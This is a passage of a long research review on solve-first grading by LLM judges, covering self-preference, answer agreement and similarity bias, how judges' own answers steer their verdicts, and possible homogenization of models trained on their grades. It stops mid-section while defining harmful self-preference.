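# Does grading against one's own answer amplify evaluator self-preference and homogenization?

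## What is solve-first grading, and why might it favour the judge's own kind of answer?

In solve-first grading, a language model, called the judge, first writes its own answer to a question. It then scores other answers, or picks the better of two, with its own in view. Developers adopted this method because judges often accepted wrong answers in mathematics, and a judge that solves the problem first catches more of them. But a judge that treats its own answer as the standard may also favour answers that resemble it, and a model trained on its grades may come to give a narrower range of answers.

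In evaluation, judges stand in for human raters, who are slow and expensive, and their verdicts decide how models rank on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). In training, a judge serves as a reward model, whose scores guide the learning of another model, the policy model. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the appeal of AI feedback to the human labelling it saves, and lists a preference for the judge's own outputs among its known biases. Such a bias distorts rankings in evaluation, and in training it can change what the next model writes.

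### How a grade becomes a training signal

*EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on improving reward models with human critiques, gives an example of how a judge's verdicts can train a policy model. The policy model writes a group of answers to one question. A judge, whose weights stay fixed, compares the answers in pairs, in a tournament that drops an answer after two losses. The final ranking becomes a reward that runs from 1 for the top answer to 0 for the bottom one. Training then makes the policy model more likely to produce answers with high rewards and less likely to produce answers with low rewards.

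That adjustment often depends only on differences within the group. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out a widely used update rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, if four answers have evenly spaced rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted values are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four excellent answers produce the same numbers as four poor ones, because the rewards come from rank alone. So if the four are equally good and the judge orders them by taste, the policy model learns the judge's taste.

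### Two designs

The practice goes back at least to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They noticed that GPT-4 could solve an elementary mathematics problem when they posed it separately, yet misjudged other models' answers to the same problem when it saw them. They tried two remedies. The first was a single prompt that contained the candidate answers and told the judge to answer the question independently before grading. In the second, which they named reference-guided judging, the judge answers the question in a separate run, without the candidates, and the experimenters then place that answer in the grading prompt as the standard for comparison.

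Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two small models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing the answers in both orders for a total of 20 judgments. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20. The failures fell to 6 when it answered the question first within the same prompt, and to 3 when it used a reference answer it had written separately. Twenty judgments are too few to put much weight on the gap between 6 and 3, but they also saw a plausible cause for it. When GPT-4 could already see the candidates' answers, it often repeated their exact mistake in its own working. Writing the answer separately removes that influence, but the judge's answer can still influence how it grades the candidates.

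A reference answer of this kind is self-generated, meaning the judge wrote it. It is verified only if someone has also checked that it is correct, which the procedure does not require.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues built solve-first grading into a reward model, RM-R1. Their prompt tells the judge to classify each question as reasoning or chat. Reasoning covers mathematics, coding and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. The judge solves these questions itself, marks off its solution, and then uses it to evaluate the two candidates for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. Chat covers open-ended conversation, stylistic rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help. For these, the judge writes a rubric of weighted criteria instead of its own answer, justifies its choice of criteria and weights, and compares the candidates against the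 rubric.

Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 in two stages. They first had it imitate just under 9,000 worked judgments by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote the roughly one quarter that were wrong. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when the judge's verdict matched the label in the data and −1 when it did not. The reward depends only on the verdict, so training affects the judge's own solution only indirectly. A judge that solves the problem incorrectly but picks the right candidate still receives the full reward.

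The best RM-R1 model averaged 81.5 across three reward-model benchmarks (RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB), against 78.8 for the strongest earlier model, which was more than twice its size, and 77.7 for GPT-4o. On RewardBench alone, that earlier model scored higher. It is harder to tell how much of the gain comes from solving first. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues compared a version that wrote rubrics for every question with one that sorted questions and solved the reasoning ones. The second version was more accurate on reasoning questions (96.3 against 94.2) but slightly less accurate on ordinary chat (92.3 against 93.0). Because sorting and solving were introduced together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the two-point gain came from solving. The top-scoring RM-R1 model also started from a model that already reasoned at length, and the abridged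 prompt that Chen and colleagues print for such models contains no instruction to solve the question.

High accuracy on a benchmark does not guarantee that a judge will work well as a reward model either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges from different points in their training as reward models, and the judge that scored best on fixed test pairs did not always produce the best policy model.

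### When the judge's answer is wrong

MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues released, includes this one: a triangle has its vertices at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3); what is its area? The standard formula takes half the absolute value of

x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂).

The three terms are 0 × (1 − 3) = 0, −1 × (3 − 0) = −3, and 3 × (0 − 1) = −3. They add up to −6, so the area is 3. As a check, the two sides that meet at the origin are perpendicular, with lengths √2 and 3√2, and half their product is also 3.

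The benchmark's reference answer, written by GPT-4, got the sign of the middle term wrong, making it +3. The sum then came to 0, which would mean that the three points lie on one line and form no triangle. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) corrected this error and others in the same set. A judge that relies on the uncorrected reference marks the answer 3 wrong and the answer 0 right. If that judge is used in a training loop, and a group contains two answers of 3 and two of 0, the update makes the sign error more likely.

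In the example, an ordinary mistake in the judge's reference answer helps every candidate that makes the same mistake and hurts every correct one. Without a reference, the judge might have been unsure, and its errors might have fallen on different candidates at random.

### Where many answers are good

The split in the RM-R1 prompt follows a sensible line. A question with one right answer gives the judge something to match: if its own solution is correct, agreement with the solution is a fair test of a candidate. A request for a travel article has no such answer. The judge's own article is one good article among thousands, and distance from it is no defect. Most of the concern about style and opinion belongs to this second kind of task, while the best-documented benefits of solving first belong to the first kind. Evidence from one should not pass for evidence about the other. (The rubric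 route has a weakness of its own, since the judge's tastes may shape the criteria it writes.)

Benchmarks do not always observe this distinction. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, gives its judge the same instruction for every prompt. The judge must write its own answer before judging any other, then compare both candidates with it and correct their mistakes. After that, it considers helpfulness, relevance and concision, as well as creativity where the task calls for it. The instruction was still in Arena-Hard's default judging prompt when Yorke tested it in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), though all 500 questions in that test were about coding or mathematics.

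Judges can also learn to solve first without being told to. At Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges by reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of answers, 17,000 to real users' prompts and 5,000 to mathematics problems. The reward again depended on the verdict. Given a simple prompt to think before deciding, the judges learned to write their own reference answers and compare the candidates with them. A prompt that doesn't mention solving is therefore weak evidence that the judge doesn't solve first.

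### Three different kinds of favouritism

"The judge prefers its own kind of answer" can mean three things, and they need different tests.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of others. For example, GPT-4 might pick its own travel article over an equally good one by another model. The preference is harmful when the other answer is objectively better, as when a judge that wrote "0" for the triangle picks its own answer over a rival's correct "3". In 2023, Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference by comparing model judges with human raters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They concluded that their data could not establish whether the models showed self-preference.

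Answer agreement means favouring any answer that reaches the judge's own conclusion, whoever wrote it. The judge whose reference answer to the triangle problem is wrong rewards every "0", including those from models it has nothing in common with. When the judge's answer is correct, favouring answers that match it is accurate grading.

Similarity bias is favour for a familiar style, background or opinion beyond what quality explains. For example, one MT-Bench prompt asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Suppose the judge would have written a cheerful list of attractions under bold headings, and it ranks someone else's cheerful list above a quiet, well-made essay. The judge has favoured its own style, even though it wrote neither post and neither has a conclusion to agree with.

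### What laboratories report

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a model that grades its own responses. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, K2 produces several responses, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics, some of which Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Certain rubrics can be mandatory, but the critic may weigh the others against what the report calls its "internal priors", which leaves room for the model's own preferences. Moonshot also keeps retraining the critic on tasks with checkable answers, to ground its judgment in an external standard. The report's description of the critic includes no step in which it writes its own answer before ranking the responses.

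DeepSeek appears to have taken the same approach. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a researcher's notes on the V4 model, the model in training also serves as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. *AudioRSI* (2026), a research paper on models that reason about sound, describes the scoring in the most detail. A copy of the policy model compares each of the policy's reasoning paths with the others in the group, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average becomes a reward, which is added to a separate reward for the outcome.

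J1 documents judges that write their own answers, and Kimi K2 documents a model that grades itself. Neither describes a policy model that does both, grading its own responses against an answer it has just written.

Self-grading also changes which bias matters. When the judge and the policy model are the same model, every candidate is the judge's own output, so self-preference in the strict sense cannot favour one over another. The candidates still differ in how closely they match the model's usual conclusion or manner. Answer agreement and similarity bias can favour the closer matches, which would push the model towards its own most typical response.

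### The suspected chain

The argument has four steps: the judge writes its own answer, that answer biases the grade, the biased grades train the policy model, and the policy model's outputs become less varied. This loss of variety, called homogenization, can occur within one model or across several that learn from similar judges. If developers then build the next judge from the less varied model, the process can repeat.

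Each connection could fail. Writing an answer first may not strengthen the preferences the judge already had. Yorke replaced Arena-Hard's criteria with a version that put accuracy first and dropped the own-answer step. The outcome changed on 26.9% of questions, against roughly 20% when she reran the same prompts. Because she changed the criteria and dropped the step together, her experiment can't show which caused the difference. If a judge does favour answers like its own, that may also reflect quality, because a capable judge's answers are often good and resembling them is then a merit. Any measurement of bias has to account for this.

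Evidence that a judge favours its own kind of answer does not show that training on its grades makes a model's answers less diverse. A small bias in the grades may have little effect beside stronger signals, such as a check on the final answer. Diversity may also fall for other reasons, and Pan and colleagues treat its collapse as a general difficulty of reinforcement learning on language models. A test of the judge's effect therefore has to compare training runs that differ only in how the judge grades.

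## How does a judge's own answer steer its verdict, and is the judge more accurate for it?

On questions with one right answer, solving the question first makes a judge more accurate if its solutions are usually correct, mainly because it stops accepting plausible mistakes. If its solutions are often wrong, solving first makes it reject correct work. Experiments on mathematics, science and factual questions support both claims. There is much less evidence about essays and other open-ended work, and some of the apparent evidence concerns a different task.

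### The judge as a hidden solver

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind RM-R1, model this idea mathematically in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. A judge with no trusted answer to consult must supply its own standard, and they assume it does so by solving the question again, whether or not it writes the solution down. They therefore call such a judge a "latent solver". Solve-first grading makes this hidden step explicit.

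The model rests on three assumptions:

- The judge forms its own answer independently of the candidate's, and this answer is correct with probability c, the judge's competence.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the wrong answers. If the question has k possible answers, there are k − 1 of these.
- The judge accepts a candidate that matches its own answer and rejects every other.

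So the judge accepts a correct candidate with probability c. It accepts a wrong candidate only when it has made the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

To measure how well a judge separates right from wrong, Chen and colleagues use a statistic called AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one correct candidate and one wrong one at random. The AUC is the probability that the judge scores the correct one higher, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge has an AUC of 1, and a judge that tosses a coin has 0.5. For a judge that can only accept or reject, the AUC depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates:

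AUC = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)] = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

A judge that solves 70% of four-option questions accepts 70% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, which gives an AUC of 0.8. A judge that solves only 25%, the rate expected from guessing, accepts 25% of both correct and wrong candidates. Its AUC is 0.5, so its verdicts carry no information. The AUC exceeds 0.5 only when the judge's accuracy, c, is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of options. When the answer is free text, such as a name or a number, k is effectively unlimited. Two independent mistakes then almost never match, and the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, or 0.85 for the judge that solves 70%.

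Evenly spread errors are the least realistic of the assumptions. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong option, and models with similar training data may choose it together. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues bring in the shared-error rate, ρ: how often the judge's own answer is the same wrong answer as the candidate's, given that the candidate is wrong. (Their name for it is the "collusion rate", though the models do not coordinate.) The formula becomes

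AUC = ½ × (1 + c − ρ)

A judge that solves 40% of four-option questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing, can still score wrong answers above right ones more often than the reverse. If its own answer matches half of the wrong candidates, its AUC is 0.45. Accuracy above 1/k is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an AUC above 0.5. When models share errors more often than chance would produce, the simpler formula gives an upper limit on the AUC. Random noise in the judge's scores also pulls the AUC towards 0.5.

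Chen and colleagues limit the model to tasks with a single answer, where the judge has neither a rubric nor outside evidence. When a quick test exists, such as whether the units of a physical quantity make sense, checking an answer can be much easier than solving the problem, and the model then underestimates the judge. They leave open-ended tasks to future work, because answers there are not simply right or wrong and the number of possible answers has no natural value.

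### Unequal grades for equal work

The model has a consequence for any study of self-preference. The following example illustrates it with invented numbers.

Suppose a judge and a rival model answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 70 right. Their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. The judge then grades both sets of answers by solving every question again, and it always reaches its original answer.

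The judge accepts all 100 of its own answers, including the 30 wrong ones. Of the rival's 70 correct answers, it accepts the 49 where it was also right and rejects the other 21. The judge was also wrong on 9 of the 30 questions the rival got wrong, and on 3 of those it chose the same option as the rival.

| Verdict | Judge's own answers | Rival's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 70 | 49 |
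| Wrong but accepted | 30 | 3 |
| Correct but rejected | 0 | 21 |
| Wrong and rejected | 0 | 27 |
| **Total accepted** | **100** | **52** |

The two models are equally good, yet the judge gives its own answers 100 marks and its rival's 52. Nothing in the procedure depends on who wrote an answer or how it reads, though a researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that the judge favors its own writing. If the judge had to choose between the two answers to each question, it would pick its own in all 48 cases where they differ. It would be right in 21 of those cases. In another 21, the rival's answer is correct, so the choice would be harmful self-preference. In the remaining 6, both answers are wrong.

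The size of the gap depends on how often the judge gives the same answer twice. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a second attempt at a question can produce a different answer. If the second attempt were as independent of the first as the rival's answers are, the judge would accept 52 of its own answers too, and the gap would vanish. If the judge repeated its old answer half the time and answered independently the other half, it would accept 76 (half of 100 plus half of 52), leaving a gap of 24. Real models tend to fail on the same questions repeatedly, so some gap is likely to remain.

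Shared errors produce a different kind of unfairness. Suppose a second rival also gets 70 right, but it fails on the same 30 questions as the judge and picks the same wrong option on 15 of them. The judge accepts 85 of its answers, compared with 52 for the first rival, even though the two rivals are equally accurate and the judge wrote neither set of answers. This effect, called answer agreement, favours models that succeed and fail on the same questions as the judge.

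### How well the measurements fit

To test their model, Chen and colleagues had Claude Haiku answer questions while an optimizer kept revising its written instructions. A judge, either Claude Sonnet or Haiku itself, scored the answers, but the scores had no effect on the system. The researchers measured each judge's competence separately by having it solve the questions without seeing a candidate answer.

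| Questions | Judge | Competence (c) | Highest AUC the model allows | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 0.267 | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, 4 options | Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

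Four of the five results stay within the limit, but this is a lenient test because a judge that performs badly for any reason would too. The mathematics result is more informative. Sonnet solved 27% of the problems, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

The exception, Haiku on the science questions, has two possible explanations. One is that differences in question difficulty inflated its AUC. Correct answers come mostly from easy questions, so a judge could score above 0.5 by giving high scores to easy questions without reading the answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this effect, and doing so lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.855 to 0.735. Haiku had answered each science question only once, which rules out this comparison. The other explanation is that a judge may solve a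 question better when it can see a candidate's working than when it works alone. A competence of 0.69 instead of 0.54 would explain the result.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with four more judges. These judges solved between 8% and 21% of the mathematics problems, and their AUCs ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. On factual questions, they solved between 33% and 80%, and their AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. The same contrast appears within a single judge, DeepSeek-V4-flash, which solved 73% of the science questions and had an AUC of 0.76 on them, but solved 8% of the mathematics problems and had an AUC of 0.31.

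The smaller judges also show why beating 1/k is not enough. DeepSeek-8B solved 37% of the science questions and MiMo-7B solved 42%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, yet their AUCs were 0.48 and 0.47. On factual questions, two small judges solved 35% and 33%, which under the model limits their AUCs to 0.675 and 0.665, but their observed AUCs were 0.75 and 0.77. These figures are not corrected for question difficulty, which added between 0.12 and 0.19 on factual questions in the main experiment, enough to explain the excess.

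A developer needs a realistic value for c to apply the test, but published scores tend to be too high. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84% when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished and 63% when they counted unfinished ones as failures.

They also ran a small trial in which the judge decided which revised instructions the system kept. On factual questions, a judge whose AUC was clearly above 0.5 accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the useful ones. A judge that could not clearly beat chance had a false-acceptance rate of 33%. Even so, runs with the better judge averaged 82.5% final accuracy, compared with 87.5% when revisions were accepted at random and 90.8% when a checker with the right answers decided. Each condition had only three runs and the results overlapped, so the difference from random acceptance may be due to chance. On mathematics,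 where the judge's AUC was below 0.5, the two runs using the judge averaged 23.8%, compared with 35.0% for random acceptance, and the two sets of results did not overlap.

### Giving the judge its own answer

In the latent-solver model, a judge's verdict depends entirely on its own answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Before You Judge* that ordinary judges depend on their own answers much less. They tested 11 judges from the Llama, Gemma, Gemini and Mistral families on 21 subtasks. Three other models answered the questions, and each judge marked one answer at a time as correct or incorrect.

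Lin and colleagues asked whether a judge's verdict tends to be right on the questions that the judge can solve. A plain correlation would mislead, because most judges say "correct" too often and so do well whenever the candidate happens to be correct. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, Mistral Large 2 marked answers as correct 22 percentage points more often than it should have. To remove this effect, they used a partial correlation. Let G be 1 if the judge solves the question and 0 if not, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the candidate's answer is right. Writing r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the partial correlation is

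r(G, J | A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √[(1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²)]

Lin and colleagues highlight 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With an ordinary prompt, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of them and never above 0.5. They then had each judge answer the question in a separate run and put that answer into the grading prompt as a reference. This raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average, and it exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations.

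A higher correlation means that the verdict follows the judge's own solution more closely, which can make the verdict more or less accurate. On MMLU Pro, when the judge's solution was right and the candidate's was wrong, the judges' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When the judge's own solution was wrong, it judged less accurately than before because it marked down correct answers that did not match its own.

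Whether a judge becomes more accurate by using its own answer as a reference depends on how often that answer is right. On MMLU Pro, the self-written reference beat the ordinary prompt only for judges that solved more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues caution that this threshold will differ between datasets, and the latent-solver model helps to explain why. The more accurate a judge already is without a reference, the more questions it must solve before its own answer improves its verdicts. On an even mix of right and wrong candidates, the share of correct verdicts from an accept-or-reject judge equals its AUC. If a judge's ordinary verdicts on ten-option questions were right 75% of the time, matching candidates to its own answer would do better only if it solved more than about 55% of the questions. If its ordinary verdicts were right 65% of the time, the threshold would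 be about 37%.

This experiment does not compare grading with and without solving the question first, because even under the ordinary prompt the judge had to solve the question independently, step by step, and then compare its final answer with the candidate's. Both conditions were therefore forms of solve-first grading, the same two that Zheng and colleagues tried in 2023.

It does suggest that telling a judge to solve the problem first may achieve little when the judge can already see the candidate's answer. The judges were told to work independently, yet their verdicts were only weakly related to what they could solve on their own. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the influence of the answers under review, which fits Zheng and colleagues' observation that GPT-4 copied candidates' mistakes into its own working. A separately written answer gives the judge a fixed comparison that helps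 it resist a plausible mistake, but relying on that comparison also gives the judge's own errors more weight.

The results on open-ended material need even more care, because no judge in this experiment wrote a story or a blog post to use as its reference. Some of the largest increases came from MT-Bench Writing, where the partial correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from 0.44 to 0.93. In that subtask, each model chose which of two existing responses was better, with a tie as the third option. The judge's "own answer" was its choice among A, B and tie, and it then had to decide whether another model had chosen correctly. The same holds for the other MT-Bench subtasks and for Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers. These results show that a judge that sees its earlier vote mostly sticks to it, but the experiment didn't test whether a judge that has written its own essay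 would mark down a good but different one.

### When the reference is wrong

If a judge leans on its reference, a wrong reference should do visible damage. Two experiments in 2026 tested this by planting errors.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues at Durham University had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions (*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, 2026). The models were GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and three human markers set the standard. Each model marked every answer three times, once with no solution, once with the correct solution and once with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for instance flipping a sign, doubling the main number or introducing a factor of ten.

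The table gives the average error as a fraction of the marks available. "Committee" is the mean of the five models' marks.

| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |
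| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 |

A correct solution helped every model, but a false one did each of them far more harm. It more than doubled Gemini's error and more than tripled Grok's. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered fully correct.

The false solutions did less harm to the ranking of answers than to the marks themselves. The rank correlation between the committee's marks and the human marks, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.849 without a solution, 0.885 with the correct one and 0.772 with the false one. An answer with sound physics still tended to get more marks than a muddled one, even though both got fewer than they deserved. A training method that uses only the order of the answers would therefore lose less than the error figures suggest. It would still lose something, because most of these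 questions carried one or two marks, where a wrong answer that matches the false solution can easily overtake a correct one.

The second experiment comes from *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training a small "student" model with a larger "teacher" as the judge. The teacher solves a problem, compares the student's solution with its own, and locates the student's first mistake. Before training, Han and colleagues tested three teachers on 100 student solutions to math problems, half of them correct. The teachers judged the solutions with their own answer as the reference, with a correct reference, and with a deliberately incorrect one.

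| Teacher | Problems it solved itself | Verdicts right, own reference | Verdicts right, correct reference | Verdicts right, incorrect reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 88% | 91% | 60% |
| Gemma3-27B | 67% | 86% | 93% | 51% |
| Unnamed state-of-the-art model | 93% | 91% | 92% | 81% |

With an incorrect reference, Gemma's verdicts were no better than chance. A judge that only matched answers to the reference would reject almost everything in this condition and score about 50%, and Gemma came close to doing so. Most of the errors appear to be rejections of correct solutions: 36 of the 50 for Qwen, 44 for Gemma and 15 for the strongest model. (The paper describes its two types of error inconsistently, but the figures make sense only on this reading.) The strongest model overrode the reference far more often, so AI judges differ in how much they defer to a bad answer.

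With their own answers as references, the two weaker teachers did better than they would have by only matching answers. Under the latent-solver model, judges that solve 65% and 67% of free-text problems should be right on at most 82.5% and 83.5% of an even mix of correct and incorrect solutions, yet these reached 88% and 86%. The excess is small for a sample of 100, and the correct solutions may have come from easier problems. But the prompt may also have helped, because it asked the teacher to go through the student's solution sentence by sentence, and a judge can spot an algebra mistake in a problem it could not have solved. Chen and colleagues exclude this kind of local check from their model. A judge that uses its own answer as one check among several is less exposed to its own mistakes than one that only compares final answers.

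In both experiments, the judges were partly following instructions. The Durham prompt instructed the models to compare the student's answer with the supplied solution and grade strictly, though it allowed credit for other clearly correct methods. The models had to give a mark immediately, without written reasoning. The Cliff prompt described the reference as an expert's work and a solution with a matching final answer as almost always correct. A judge allowed to doubt the reference might do better. Planted errors also differ from natural ones. A factor of ten inserted into a correct solution may be easy to notice, whereas a judge is likely to repeat the reasoning behind its own mistake. The harm that Lin and colleagues found from self-written wrong answers is more direct evidence on solve-first grading, while the planted errors show how strongly a judge can defer to a reference.

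The damage carries over into training but is milder. Cliff normally checks the teacher's solutions automatically and ignores the teacher on any problem where its solution is wrong. When Han and colleagues removed the check, a student built on Qwen3-4B lost 1.9 points of average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-32B as its teacher, 1.4 with Gemma, and 0.8 with the strongest teacher. A second student, Phi-4-mini, lost 1.8, 2.6 and 0.3 points with the same teachers, in the same order. With unchecked solutions from the two weaker teachers, Phi-4-mini ended at 49.7% and 48.3%, no better than the 49.8% it reached through ordinary training without a teacher.

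### Questions without a single answer

Even a correct reference can make a judge too strict. In the Durham experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had scored at zero, and showing the models the correct solution cut this to 2. But the number of answers that the humans had given full marks and all five models scored at zero rose from 9 to 12. The textbook gave the difference between two football pitches as 9.4 yards, for example, and the models rejected the more exact 9.361. They also rejected reasonable order-of-magnitude estimates, such as the number of books that would fit in a library. A reference is only one acceptable answer, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of an error when a question has many acceptable answers.

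In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, a Scale AI study, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed questions in a single step and generate no text, so they cannot work through a problem before judging. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer for each prompt, and the decision model judged whether a response's final answer agreed with it.

JudgeBench is a benchmark of paired responses in which one is objectively correct. Without a reference answer, the decision models picked the correct response between 67% and 85% of the time. With one, 11 of the 14 models reached between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 judging with extended reasoning (93.1%). Kev-4B, the weakest model without a reference, rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. Most of the difficulty on JudgeBench evidently lies in finding the right answer, since even a small model can match responses against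 an answer supplied by a competent solver.

The results were mixed on RewardBench 2, where the judge must choose the best of four responses and many prompts have no single checkable answer. For 11 of the 14 models, the reference was less accurate than a checklist, in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about criteria such as correctness, instruction-following and completeness. The gaps were largest where the reference had least to do with quality. On prompts that test whether a response follows precise instructions, Kev-4B chose correctly 50% of the time with the checklist but 28% with the reference, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On prompts that test whether a response stays on topic, it scored 70% with the reference and 93% when asked only to pick the best response.

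Over RewardBench 2 as a whole, though, ten of the 14 models did better with the reference than when they simply chose among the four responses. The four strongest did worse, by 1 to 8 points. The benchmark includes questions with definite answers, and the reference helps weak judges so much on those that the gain can outweigh their losses on other questions. Strong judges have less room to improve on the questions with definite answers, and they lose more on the others.

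The reference also removed a stylistic bias. On RM-Bench, another set of paired responses, Kev-4B's accuracy in a simple choice was 26 points lower when the wrong response was more elaborate than when the right one was. With the reference, this gap disappeared. When the judge only checks whether the final answer matches the reference, length and polish can have little effect on the verdict. For tasks with definite answers, a reference may therefore replace a bias towards impressive presentation with a bias towards agreement with whoever wrote the reference.

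Subramanian's study used references written by GPT-5.6, so it measures how a strong solver's answer affects a weaker judge. A judge that wrote its own references would make errors in them at its own rate. The judges also saw only a final answer or a summary of one to three sentences, and had to check for agreement on that alone. A solve-first judge grading an essay would have its own full essay in view, and could compare the candidate's structure, tone and point of view with its own.

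The Durham study did include essays, 275 of them in 55 scripts, on topics such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Its references were general notes on what an essay might include, and these did not help the models to rank the scripts. However, the human markers barely agreed with each other, with an average rank correlation of 0.054 between two markers, so there was little consistent ranking for the models to match. When Yeadon and colleagues added sample essays with their marks, the committee's average error fell from 12.9 marks out of 100 to 3.2, but its rank correlation with the human marks remained near zero, so it still could not tell which essays the examiners preferred.

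## How strongly do AI judges favour their own outputs once quality is allowed for?

On questions with a right answer, AI judges favour their own outputs much less than early measurements suggested. Most of the measured effect came from judges that could not tell right answers from wrong ones on questions they had failed themselves, and that accepted other models' wrong answers almost as readily as their own. On some tests, a few large models still show a bias of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points once this is allowed for. On open-ended work, models from 2026 still rank their own answers higher than other judges do. It is unclear how much of that gap is bias and how much is a different view of quality.

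If a judge picks its own answer in 80 of 100 comparisons, it may be biased, or its answer may have been better 80 times. Any measure of self-preference therefore needs an estimate of how often the judge should have picked its own answer. The experiments since 2024 differ mainly in where they get that estimate.

### Summaries without a standard

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a human, without being told who wrote which. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the summaries, and averaged the model's confidence in its own summary.

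These pairs had no human ratings of quality, so the paper compared the judges' confidence instead. Suppose GPT-4 has a confidence of 0.7 in its own summaries against GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 judged the difference in quality the same way, its confidence in its own summaries would be 0.3, and the two numbers would add up to 1. For every pair of judges, the sum was greater than 1, which means each judge had more confidence in its own summaries than the other judge had in them. We can't tell from the sum which judge was wrong, because nobody had established which summary was better. The choices were also unstable, as swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

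Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models preferred their own text because they recognised it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others' with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition.

### Questions with a checkable answer

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured quality objectively by using tasks that a program can mark: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

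The researchers separated three quantities. The overall rate is the share of all comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer. The legitimate rate covers comparisons where exactly one answer is correct and the judge picked its own, and gives the share in which its own was the correct one. For harmful self-preference, they count only the cases where the judge was wrong and its rival was right:

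harmful self-preference = (times the judge picks its own wrong answer) / (times its own answer is wrong and the rival's is right)

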